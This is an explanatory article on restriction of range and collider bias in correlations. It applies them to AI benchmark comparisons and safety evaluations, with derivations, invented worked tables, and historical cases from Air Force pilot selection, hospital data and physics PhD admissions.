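# Restriction of range in AI evaluation and safety research

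## What restriction of range is and where it enters AI evaluation

Restriction of range is a statistical effect that arises when a sample varies less on some trait than the wider group a researcher wants to describe. Correlations involving that trait are then different in the sample, usually weaker. The effect is a standing concern in psychometrics, the science of mental testing, because universities and employers see the later performance of only the applicants they accepted. Researchers who evaluate AI systems encounter it whenever they test only the strongest systems, keep only the hardest questions or ask only experts to judge.

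Restriction of range can affect comparisons of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings from three automatic tests with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They calculated the agreement for the Arena's top fifteen models, then for the top ten and the top five. They found that two rankings can agree well over a wide range of models and still agree poorly about the few at the top.

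When five models are nearly equal in quality, small measurement errors determine their order on each test, so two rankings can agree poorly even if both tests work. The tests may stop working for strong models, but low agreement among these five does not establish that.

### One set of scores, two correlations

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Pearson's coefficient, written *r*, uses the scores themselves and is high when plotting one set against the other gives points near a rising straight line. Spearman's, written ρ, uses only the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both sets have the same order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses Spearman's to compare tests because scores flatten out near the maximum, so the relation between two tests stops being a straight line. The standard deviation,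 which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out the scores are. A study's sample is the set of cases it measures, and its target population is the set its conclusion covers or should cover.

Suppose only eight models exist, each with a test score and a user rating, both out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Test score | User rating | Rank on test | Rank with users |
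|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 84 | 76 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 72 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 78 | 86 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 66 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 54 | 62 | 6 | 5 |
| G | 42 | 50 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 30 | 22 | 8 | 8 |

Over all eight models, *r* is 0.93 and ρ is 0.90. Over the top four alone, *r* drops to 0.37 and ρ to 0.40, even though the test is just as accurate for them. The two scores lie eight points apart for every model, and in both groups one more point on the test goes with one more point of user rating on average. Only the spread differs. The standard deviation of the test scores is 19.6 for the eight models and 3.2 for the top four, so the spread ratio *u* (the sample's standard deviation divided by the target population's) is about 0.16. The eight-point discrepancy weakens the correlation more among the top four because it is as large as the distance between A and D, but small compared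 with the 56 points between A and H.

Among the bottom four models, *r* is still 0.86 because their test scores span 36 points, so having only four models does not explain the drop. A short formula predicts the drop using only *u* and the full correlation.

Small numbers are a further problem in real samples. *RSI Arena* (2026) calculates that a correlation over ten models must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes inside companies, has both problems. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes were within 0.2 points of one another, and one model that ranked second on the benchmark ranked fifth on the real changes.

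### The same effect in people

Medical researchers have made this mistake with much larger samples. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discussed a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist measurement and body mass index (BMI) correlated at 0.85. The researchers split the patients by BMI, found little or no correlation among those with a BMI between 25 and 35, and concluded that doctors should take particular care to measure the waists of patients in that band. Bland and Altman took measurements from a different group, where the correlation was 0.82, and split them into four bands of BMI. The correlation fell in every band. BMI varies less within a band and so accounts for less of the variation in waists, and if all the patients had the same BMI it could account for none. A correlation therefore depends on the population measured as well as on the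 two variables.

Bland and Altman had data across the full range, which selectors usually lack because nobody records how rejected applicants would have performed. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, describe an exception from the American Air Force. Among trainees the Air Force admitted based on an entry test, test scores correlated at only 0.18 with later performance on the course. When it admitted everyone who had taken the test, the correlation was 0.64.

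Wiberg and Sundström's own data come from Sweden, where learner drivers normally have to pass a theory test before taking the practical one. The road authority waived that rule during a trial in 2006. Theory scores correlated with the number of failings in the practical test at −0.28 among all 2,254 examinees, but at only −0.12 among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test. The correlations are negative because people with higher theory scores tended to have fewer failings. The standard deviation of the theory scores was 6.28 in the full group and 3.05 among those who passed, so *u* was about 0.49. Both examples involve direct selection, in which people are selected on the measured trait itself. In indirect selection, they are selected on something correlated with that trait, as when a firm hires based on interviews and later studies its employees' test scores.

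When a sample covers a narrow range, a low correlation cannot distinguish a good instrument from a bad one. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* reports a test of a wearable sensor on healthy young adults whose resting blood oxygen lay between 94 and 100 per cent. The sensor's readings correlated poorly with those of a reference device, which the paper attributes to the uniformity of the group. The low correlation could not count against the sensor, but a broken sensor that produced random numbers around 97 would also have had a low correlation. The case for the sensor therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the size of its errors in percentage points.

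### Benchmarks, capability scores and model families

In AI research the instrument is usually a benchmark, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dataset of questions or tasks together with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks test skills such as reasoning or coding, while safety benchmarks score conduct: whether a model complies with harmful requests, refuses harmless ones or answers truthfully. Researchers care how closely scores on the two kinds correlate, because if a safety benchmark mostly tracks skill, a gain in general capability can easily be presented as progress on safety. This practice, called safetywashing, is the subject of *Safetywashing* (2024).

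That comparison needs a capability score, one number that summarises a model's results on many general benchmarks. Often this is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the results that captures the most variation between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty. On that scale, Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, scored 1.40 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ten best models were within about 0.2 of one another, so a study of those ten alone would cover roughly a sixth of the distance between Claude 2.0 and GPT-5.

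Ho and colleagues modelled their scale on item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models that use the same answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's, or "item's", difficulty and discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of IRT to 192 language models. In that version, the chance of passing an item is one half when ability equals difficulty, and discrimination is how steeply that chance rises as ability passes that point.

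Models also come in families, which are groups of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or an earlier model they were built from. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, for example, belong to the same family. Models in a family tend to score alike, so fifty models provide fewer than fifty independent observations. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families, and they resampled whole families at a time to estimate the uncertainty of their correlations.

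### Where selection enters

Evaluators first choose which models to test. They may test only a few because covering more models takes substantially more computation and money, as the survey of coding benchmarks in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found. They may also favor frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, because most readers want to know about those. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), for example, used twenty of the top models on Chatbot Arena to check the benchmark Arena-Hard against human preferences.

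The choice of models can also widen the range. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* calls it range enhancement when a sample varies more than the population. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warned that the figure depends heavily on which models each benchmark covers. One of its benchmarks spans models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order, so a correlation from such a sample is too high for somebody interested only in current models.

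Evaluators also choose which prompts (the questions or instructions a model receives) to keep, largely for quality. An item that every model passes, or that every model fails, adds expense but no information about how the models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, which together with unanswered ones numbered 188 out of 5,255. Evaluators sometimes replace a whole test for the same reason. Frontier models now routinely exceed 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes the turn to harder, expert-written questions that followed. Evaluators also drop items to limit cost. Desai and colleagues ran only 1,000 items from any benchmark that had more. A random draw leaves the spread of difficulty roughly unchanged, whereas keeping only hard prompts narrows it, which leaves a study little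 chance of finding out how difficulty relates to anything else, such as how often models refuse.

Selection enters in a third place, the choice of judges. Evaluators recruit experts because a layperson often cannot tell whether the answer to a specialised question is right. One of the benchmarks examined in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had gone through several rounds of review by its creators and nine subject-matter experts. Skilled judges are expensive, and human checks tend to be small anyway. In *PersistBench* (2026), six annotators supplied 150 ratings of eight models, which the researchers said were too few to estimate the gaps between models precisely. An expert panel may well give better verdicts, but its members differ so little in expertise that their ratings cannot be used to test whether expertise changes a verdict.

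### Which population?

Most of these choices are sensible. Whether a narrow range makes a reported correlation misleading depends on which population the range is narrow compared with, and whether the conclusion drawn from the correlation is about that population.

In the invented table, 0.37 and 0.93 are both correct calculations from the same scores, and the target population determines which one applies. A company that has to pick one of models A to D has those four as its target population. The test is a poor guide to that choice, as 0.37 indicates, and "correcting" the figure to 0.93 would mislead the company. A researcher who wants to know whether the test captures what users value in models generally has all eight as the target population, and for that purpose 0.37 is far too low.

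Asking the second question also reveals mismatches that have little to do with narrowness. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models tested in thousands of academic papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper lagged by 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated their testing date and named a model scored on the index, so estimated dates may account for part of the larger figure. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. A correlation in such a paper may be accurate for the older models in its sample but a poor guide to the ones its readers use.

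## How selecting on one trait shrinks or inflates a correlation

The correlation dropped from 0.93 among all eight invented models to 0.37 among the top four. The formula that predicts this drop can be derived in a few lines of algebra, which also show which part of a relationship is unaffected by selection.

### Direct selection

Here X is the test score and Y is the user rating. In the table, the average of Y rose by one point for each additional point of X, and every model's rating was eight points above or below the average for its test score. The formula assumes that the average of Y rises or falls with X along a straight line, which statisticians call a linear regression of Y on X, and that the scatter of Y around the line is the same size at every value of X. These scores meet both assumptions exactly.

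Suppose a researcher keeps only some of the models, choosing them by X alone. Among models with the same X, the selection doesn't depend on Y, so those that remain have the same average Y and the same scatter as before. The line therefore keeps its slope, but the spread of X changes.

The correlation depends on all three, because it equals the slope times the standard deviation of X, divided by the standard deviation of Y. To keep the algebra short, measure X and Y in units that give each a standard deviation of 1 in the target population. The slope is then simply *r*. The variance of Y (the square of its standard deviation) is 1, of which the line accounts for r² and the scatter for 1 − r². After selection the standard deviation of X equals the spread ratio *u*, so the line accounts for r²u² while the scatter still contributes 1 − r². The variance of Y is now 1 + r²(u² − 1), and the correlation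 in the sample is

r′ = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

For the top four models, *u* is 0.16 and the formula gives a correlation of 0.37. For the bottom four, *u* is 0.68 and the formula gives 0.86. Both agree with the correlations calculated directly from the scores. The formula describes Pearson's *r*. Spearman's ρ usually falls too, but the formula only approximates how much. With the full-range ρ of 0.90, it gives 0.32 for the top four, whose actual ρ was 0.40.

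The calculation is easier to do by hand with the ratio r/√(1 − r²), which is the spread in Y that comes from the line divided by the spread that comes from the scatter. Direct selection multiplies this ratio by *u*. For example, a correlation of 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If X follows a normal distribution and a study keeps only the 10% of cases with the highest X, *u* is about 0.41. The ratio then falls to 0.55, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.48.

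The table applies the formula to other cases, again assuming a normal distribution for the three cut-offs.

| Sample | *u* | *r* = 0.30 becomes | *r* = 0.50 becomes | *r* = 0.80 becomes | *r* = 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Twice the target's spread | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

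Much of the narrowing happens at the first cut. Discarding the lower half of the cases reduces *u* to 0.60, whereas going from the top tenth to the top hundredth reduces it only from 0.41 to 0.31, because the upper tail of a bell curve is long and thin. Very strong correlations also shrink less than moderate ones. Two tests that correlate at 0.95 across the full range still correlate at 0.78 in the top tenth, so a correlation near zero there would need some explanation besides the narrow range.

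The last row shows range enhancement, which occurs, for example, when a study of the models now on sale adds enough old and weak ones to double the spread of capability. The correlation then rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and the share of the variance in Y that X accounts for (the square of the correlation) rises from 25% to 57%, although X is no better at distinguishing the models on sale.

### What happens to the slope

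Direct selection on X does not change the slope, so narrow and wide samples should give the same estimate, on average, of how many points of Y go with one point of X. The estimate from the narrow sample is less precise because the uncertainty of a slope grows as the spread of X shrinks. A study confined to the top 10% on X needs about six times as many cases to estimate the slope as precisely as a study of the full range.

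The slope also has to stay in the original units. Many papers first rescale each variable to have a standard deviation of 1 within their own sample. With a single predictor, this makes the slope equal to the correlation, so it loses its advantage.

Nor can the slope replace the correlation for somebody who must choose among a few similar models, because it contains no information about scatter.

### Indirect selection

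Researchers often select on something other than the two traits they correlate. A group might choose models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, and then correlate a benchmark score X with a safety score Y. Compute is then a third variable, Z, and *u* is its spread ratio.

The derivation again separates what selection changes from what it leaves alone. X and Y must each follow a straight line in Z, with constant scatter, and the correlation between the two scatters must be the same at every value of Z. Give all three variables a standard deviation of 1 in the target population, and write rxy for the correlation between X and Y, and likewise rxz and ryz. Z accounts for rxz² of the variance of X and ryz² of the variance of Y. It also accounts for rxz·ryz of their covariance, the average product of their deviations from the mean, which at the start equals rxy. Selection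 multiplies each of these parts by u² and leaves the remainder as it was. Dividing the new covariance by the two new standard deviations gives

r′xy = (rxy + rxz·ryz(u² − 1)) / √((1 + rxz²(u² − 1))(1 + ryz²(u² − 1)))

Suppose a benchmark score correlates at 0.9 with compute, a safety score correlates at 0.5 with compute, and the two scores correlate at 0.5 with each other. Keeping only the top 10% of models by compute reduces the variance of compute to 0.169 of its original value (u²). Compute accounts for 0.45 of the original covariance of 0.50 between the scores, and this part shrinks to 0.076. The other 0.05 is unchanged, so the new covariance is 0.126. The variance of the benchmark score falls from 1 to 0.327, and that of the safety score from 1 to 0.792, so the product of their standard deviations is 0.509. Dividing 0.126 by 0.509 gives a correlation of about 0.25, half the original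 0.5.

A researcher who overlooked compute and saw only that benchmark scores had a narrow range would get a different answer. The benchmark's spread ratio is 0.57, which gives a correlation of 0.31 under the direct formula. The slope no longer stays the same either. It falls from 0.50 to 0.39 because, in this example, compute provides a little information about safety beyond what the benchmark score provides, and selecting on compute removes some of it. If compute had been related to safety only through the benchmark (which would make ryz 0.45), the slope would have stayed at 0.50 and the direct formula would have been right.

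Indirect selection can also raise a correlation while narrowing the range. Suppose a test correlates at 0.5 with user ratings, and users like long answers, so answer length correlates at 0.7 with ratings but not at all with the test. If a study keeps only the 10% of models with the longest answers, the correlation between the test and ratings rises to 0.65, because selection removes most of the noise that differences in length added to the ratings. But if rxz·ryz is positive and large enough, the formula's numerator becomes negative and the correlation changes sign. This possibility matters most when researchers select on a combination of traits.

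### From heredity to pilot selection

The distinction between slope and correlation is as old as the correlation coefficient. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton introduced the symbol *r* for "reversion", the slope that relates offspring to parents. In *Life of Francis Galton*, Pearson points out that this slope equals the modern correlation only if both generations vary equally. He also observes that Galton assumed linear regression and equal scatter, the two assumptions behind the direct formula, without discussing them.

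A question about evolution led Karl Pearson to study selection. Naturalists had hoped that the correlation between two organs might be the same in every local race of a species, so that it could be used to identify the species. Measurements of crabs at first seemed to support this, but closer analysis showed that the correlation differed between races. In a long paper of 1903, Pearson argued that natural selection would produce such differences, and he worked out how selecting on some organs changes the correlations among the others. The paper's referee, Glaisher (1902, *Referee's report by James Whitbread Lee Glaisher*), thought that it read like part of a book and used more mathematics than its questions required.

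Pearson's proof assumed normal distributions both before and after selection, which would have ruled out the most common case, a sharp cut-off. But in a 1909 footnote, he maintained that the formulas were "true far beyond the range of the Gaussian distribution". Aitken restated Pearson's results in matrix form, for any number of selected variables, in *Note on selection from a multivariate normal population*. Then, in *A further note on multivariate selection* (1936), he quoted the footnote and argued that the results hold for any population and any manner of selecting on the chosen variables.

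That is right about the manner of selection, but it allows too many kinds of population. If Y is the square of X, and X follows a bell curve around zero, the correlation over the whole range is zero because Y rises equally on both sides. The direct formula therefore gives zero for every sample, yet the correlation among cases with positive X is 0.94. In 1943, D. N. Lawley gave the correct conditions, which do not include normality. The unselected variables must have linear regressions on the selected ones, and the scatter around those regressions must not depend on the selected variables.

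Psychologists in the American Army Air Forces needed the formulas at about the same time. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, credits them to Pearson and sets out three cases for selection on a single variable. Case 1, which rarely came up in practice, is selection on one of the two traits when only the spread of the other is known. Case 2 is direct selection, and Case 3 is selection on a third variable. For selection on several variables, he gives a general solution that E. Reeve had derived in an unpublished report, assuming linearity and constant scatter, and that A. P. Horst of the Aviation Psychology Program had reached independently. Thorndike's report became the basis of his 1949 textbook, *Personnel selection; test and measurement techniques*, whose treatment of direct and indirect selection psychologists have widely cited since.

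### The pilots admitted regardless of score

Applicants for pilot training in the Air Forces first took a written Qualifying Examination. Those who passed took a battery of paper and apparatus tests, and psychologists combined the scores into a "stanine", a weighted score from 1 to 9. By the end of 1944 the minimum stanine was excluding about 70% of the new trainees who took the battery. The psychologists therefore had training results only for the men they had expected to do well.

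In 1943 the psychologists arranged an exception, in which examining boards around the country recruited 1,311 men without regard to their examination scores. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) includes Thorndike's account of this. Formulas for estimating the missing results already existed, but the psychologists wanted to check the assumptions behind them and thought that real outcomes would convince laymen more than calculations. The men still had to be between 18 and 27 and pass a physical examination. Their service records omitted the stanine, so the flying schools could not know who had scored badly.

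The group was not quite a random sample of applicants, because the men had volunteered to skip a preliminary college course to start flying school, and earn a cadet's pay, sooner. But 41.9% of them had failed the Qualifying Examination, and selection would normally have kept those men out of the data. Only about 20% of the whole group completed advanced training and earned their wings.

Thorndike compared 1,036 of these men with the 136 among them who would have met the standards used at the end of the war. The figures are validities, which here means correlations with success in training. Because the outcome was pass or fail, he used the biserial correlation, which estimates what *r* would be if the schools had recorded flying proficiency on a continuous scale.

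| Score | All 1,036 men | The 136 who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The top row is the source of the Air Force figures that Wiberg and Sundström cite. Both numbers come from one intake, from which Thorndike later picked out the 136. To qualify, a man had to pass the Qualifying Examination and have a stanine of 7, so the selection was on two scores, although textbooks often use it to illustrate selection on one.

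If stanines followed a bell curve and the 136 men were simply the top 13%, *u* would be 0.43 and the direct formula would predict a fall in the correlation from 0.64 to 0.34. Thorndike found 0.18. The gap is not strong evidence against the formula, because chance could move a correlation based on only 136 men by nearly 0.2 in either direction, and the second requirement narrowed the group further. Thorndike put little weight on the exact values but stressed the size of the shifts, and concluded that without correction the raw correlations "would often have been meaningless". Anyone who had judged the complex coordination test by the qualified men alone would have rejected it, although it was a fair predictor across all the men.

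DuBois also gives validities for everyone who passed the Qualifying Examination, whatever their stanine. These allow a cleaner check because the selection is indirect and on one variable, the examination score. If examination scores were roughly normal, removing the bottom 41.9% makes *u* about 0.64. The examination's correlation with success was about 0.50. The last column below shows the result of applying the indirect formula to those two numbers and the figures in the table.

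| Test | Correlation with the examination | Validity, all men | Validity, men who passed | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Instrument comprehension II | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Dial and table reading | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination reaction time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
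| Rudder control | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

General information, the test most like the examination, lost the most validity, while rudder control, an apparatus test with little in common with a written exam, lost none. The account in DuBois reports the same pattern across the whole battery, with a few exceptions that may be due to chance. The formula mostly predicts this pattern but overestimates the loss in every row, by 0.01 to 0.07. All six rows involve the same men and the same outcome, so a single peculiarity of the group could have affected them all.

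Selection can therefore change the order of the correlations in a study as well as lower them. Among all the men, the general information test was slightly more valid than the rudder control test, but among those who had passed the examination it was clearly less valid. A researcher comparing tests within a selected group is likely to undervalue the tests that most resemble the selection rule.

### When the formulas fail

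Curved relations are the most obvious problem. The example of Y as the square of X is extreme, but milder curves matter too. If Y levels off at high values of X, the slope is flatter among the top cases than it is overall, and the correlation there will be lower than the formula predicts. If Y rises ever more steeply, the correlation will usually be higher than predicted. A researcher with data over the full range can plot them to check for a curve, but one who has only the selected cases may see a straight line and be unable to tell that the relation bends at lower values of X.

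Unequal scatter can make the formula just as wrong, even when the line is straight. In the earlier example, the population correlation is 0.80 and the formula gives 0.48 for the top 10%. If the scatter among those cases is half the population average, their correlation is 0.74. If it is twice the average, their correlation is 0.26. Both are plausible for AI models. Top developers may all train for the same tests in similar ways, which would make their models more alike than equally matched models lower down, or they may specialise, which would make their models less alike.

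Selection on Y causes an error that is harder to notice. The direct formula still gives the right correlation if *u* is the spread ratio of Y, since a correlation is the same in both directions. But suppose the original correlation is 0.80, and a researcher keeps the top 10% by Y but treats this as selection on X. The spread ratio of X in that sample is 0.68, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.67, whereas the true figure is 0.48. The slope of Y on X, which selection on X would have left unchanged, falls from 0.80 to 0.29. Comparisons of benchmarks often select on Y. When Perlitz and colleagues narrowed their comparison to the Chatbot Arena's top five, they selected on the human ranking that the automatic tests were meant to predict. That was a sensible way to study the top of the leaderboard, but a slope estimated from those five models would not apply to the rest.

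Selection may also change what Y measures. Thorndike doubted that flying schools still failed students for the same reasons after their intake improved. The administration pressed the schools to keep failing a standard proportion, so instructors had to choose whom to fail from men of similar ability. He suspected that they increasingly based the choice on things other than flying proficiency. No formula based on spread can correct for this, because passing or failing no longer means the same thing in the selected and unselected groups. Something similar could happen when people have to pick the better of two AI answers. If both are correct, people may choose by tone or layout, when they would have chosen between weaker models' answers by accuracy.

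Finally, *u* may be uncertain. According to the textbook chapter *Indirect Selection*, the standard deviation of the target population is often hard to obtain. Thorndike had trouble with it even though the Air Forces had tested enormous numbers of applicants. The stanine scale was designed to have a standard deviation of 1.96. A bonus for previous flying experience raised the pilots' figure, so the psychologists assumed 2.10, but the men who arrived from month to month often varied less than that. Overestimating the population's standard deviation makes *u* too small and exaggerates the effect of selection. Researchers who study language models have a harder time because they have no complete list of models from which to calculate the figure, and must first decide whether old, unreleased and slightly modified models belong to the population.

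## How selecting on two traits can reverse a correlation

When the relation is a straight line with even scatter, selecting on one trait cannot turn a positive correlation negative, however narrow the range, because the direct formula multiplies *r* by the spread ratio, which is never negative. Selecting on two traits at once can change the sign. If a study keeps cases because they did well on some combination of X and Y, traits that are positively correlated in the population can be negatively correlated in the sample.

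### Colliders and Berkson's paradox

A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from the two causes meet. The textbook chapter *Covariates* retells an example from Elwert and Winship's 2014 review, in which talent and beauty both help people succeed in Hollywood. Suppose the two traits are unrelated in the general population. A successful actor who lacks one must then have the other. Anyone who studies only successful actors will therefore find a negative correlation between talent and beauty, although neither affects the other.

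The effect is also called Berkson's paradox, after the medical statistician Joseph Berkson. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) warned against using hospital patients' records to judge whether two diseases, such as diabetes and gallbladder inflammation, tend to occur together. Either disease can put a person in hospital, so being a patient is a collider.

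In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, diabetes and gallbladder disease each affect 1,000, and 100 people have both, as expected if the diseases are independent. The hospital admits half the people with only one disease, three quarters of those with both and 1% of those with neither. Its patients are then 75 people with both diseases, 450 with diabetes alone, 450 with gallbladder disease alone and 81 with neither. In the town, 10% of people have gallbladder disease whether or not they have diabetes, but in the hospital the rate is 14% among diabetic patients and 85% among the others.

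Autopsy records can be selected in the same way, because they include only people who have died. *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's recollections, describes a professor who claimed from autopsy records that hardening of the arteries and cancer were negatively correlated. The statistician and a physician, Willem van der Linden, constructed a numerical example in which different risks of death made two unrelated diseases negatively correlated in autopsies. The example showed that autopsies alone could not establish a relationship between hardening of the arteries and cancer, though it did not prove that the two were unrelated.

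An unrepresentative sample can distort associations as well as averages, though researchers often assume that the associations will be roughly right. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues against this assumption for large health studies, because taking part in a study can be a collider. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) notes that selecting on something the collider influences has the same kind of effect as selecting on the collider itself. If release is a collider for AI models, choosing models by their number of users could also distort a correlation, since few people can use a model before its release.

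### The algebra of a sum

The simplest selection on two traits uses their sum. Let X be a model's capability and Y its safety, and assume they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r* and standard deviations of 1. Let S = X + Y, which has variance 2(1 + *r*), and D = X − Y, which has variance 2(1 − *r*). S and D are uncorrelated because X and Y have the same variance, and because S and D are jointly normal, they are also independent. Selecting on S therefore doesn't change the distribution of D.

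X is half of S + D, and Y is half of S − D. Each therefore has a variance of (Var S + Var D)/4, and their covariance is (Var S − Var D)/4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

r = (Var S − Var D) / (Var S + Var D)

In other words, the correlation is positive when models differ more in their totals than in the gap between their two scores. Selecting on the total reduces the first kind of difference but not the second. If *u* is the spread ratio of S, selection multiplies Var S by u², and the correlation becomes

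r′ = (u²(1 + r) − (1 − r)) / (u²(1 + r) + (1 − r))

Suppose capability and safety are independent and a study keeps the top 10% of models by their sum, which makes u² 0.169. The variance of the sum falls from 2 to 0.338, while the variance of the difference stays at 2. The correlation among the models kept is (0.338 − 2)/(0.338 + 2), or −0.71. If the true correlation is 0.5 instead, the variance of the sum falls from 3 to 0.507, the variance of the difference stays at 1, and the correlation among the models kept becomes −0.33.

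| Kept, by sum | *r* = 0 becomes | *r* = 0.30 becomes | *r* = 0.50 becomes | *r* = 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | −0.47 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Top 10% | −0.71 | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
| Top 1% | −0.82 | −0.70 | −0.55 | −0.07 |

The first column also shows how strong a true correlation must be to still look positive after selection. In the top 10%, any true correlation below 0.71 looks negative.

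The formula for indirect selection gives the same results when the sum is the third variable, and it also covers rules other than an equally weighted sum. If capability counts twice as much as safety, independent traits correlate at −0.63 in the top 10% rather than −0.71. As the weight on safety approaches zero, the rule becomes direct selection on capability and the negative correlation disappears. Other influences on the choice also weaken the effect. If a third, unrelated factor counts as much as capability and safety each do, the correlation is −0.38.

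Selecting a middle band of total scores distorts the correlation between two traits more than selecting the top scores. *The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, simulated 180 pupils whose intelligence and hard work correlated at about 0.35, and divided them into six classes by academic results. Within classes, cleverer pupils tended to be lazier, but less so in the top and bottom classes. If results were the sum of the two traits, the formula would give a correlation of about −0.94 in the third class and −0.41 in the top one. The third class has both a lower and an upper limit on results, so its pupils have nearly equal totals, whereas the top class has no upper limit and includes a few pupils who excel at both. A study of models with similar overall ratings resembles the third class.

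### A dispute over physics admissions

Graduate admissions are a well-studied human case. Committees let a strength offset a weakness, so an applicant with poor grades may get in on high test scores, and one with low scores may get in on research experience.

Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, followed 3,962 students who entered 24 American physics programs between 2000 and 2010. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of finishing the doctorate change with each predictor while the others stay fixed. The predictors included undergraduate grades and scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test with quantitative and verbal sections and a separate physics test. Miller and colleagues fitted the model to all the students, to the Americans, and to American men and women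 separately. Grades were a statistically significant predictor in all four versions, the quantitative score in two, and the physics score in none. They concluded that the usual criteria predict completion less well than admissions committees assume.

In reply, Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, objected that the study included only admitted students. Those with low scores had probably impressed the committees in other ways, such as through research or letters of recommendation, which the regression left out. If test scores and these other credentials are independent and equally important, admitting everyone with an above-average total gives the two a correlation of −0.47 among admitted students, the same figure as in the table. Low scorers in this group then do better than their scores would suggest, so the test appears less useful than it is.

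Selecting on two traits can greatly reduce the slope of success on test score. Suppose that success is the sum of test score, research ability and luck, and that test score and research ability are independent among applicants. Among all applicants, each extra point on the test then goes with one extra point of success on average. Among the top half by the sum of the two traits, the slope is only 0.53, and among the top 10% it is 0.29. Selecting on test score alone would leave the slope at 1.

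Weissman thought the study had made this problem worse by controlling for program rank, in three tiers. Students in the highest tier had about twice the odds of finishing. If top programs are easier to complete, controlling for rank is right, because otherwise some of the program's effect would be attributed to test scores. But if top programs attract students with better research records and letters, controlling for rank compares students with similar overall credentials, which strengthens the negative correlation. Weissman favoured the second explanation but had no data that could settle the question.

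Weissman also raised an objection unrelated to colliders. The quantitative and physics scores correlated at 0.55, so they accounted for some of the same differences between students. Weissman estimated that a combined score would have had an effect of about 4.5 standard errors across all students, far beyond the usual threshold for significance.

Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020), in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”*, removed the tiers and gave each program its own baseline. The physics score's coefficient was 0.0058, with a standard error of 0.0031, close to the 0.005 they had published. They took this as evidence that collider bias was minimal. Weissman answered that they had replaced three tiers with a finer division, individual programs. His answer is persuasive because Miller and colleagues had also measured each score relative to the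 average in the student's own program, so their check still compared students whom the same committee had admitted.

The two sides also had different target populations. Miller and colleagues said they were not trying to validate the test for everyone who takes it. Weissman replied that dropping the test would let in people whom programs currently turn away, so those people's outcomes are what matter. The students' quantitative scores did fall in a narrow range. The middle half spanned 10 percentile points, compared with 22 for all test takers who intended to study physics. The response describes this ratio as about two-thirds, but it is less than half. On the physics test, the spans were much closer, at 43 and 49 points.

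Neither side could measure the negative correlation that Weissman described, because it is between test scores and credentials missing from the data. Undergraduate grades were in the data, and among enrolled students they had a weak positive correlation (0.18) with both the quantitative and the physics scores. Pooling programs of very different selectivity may have kept that correlation positive.

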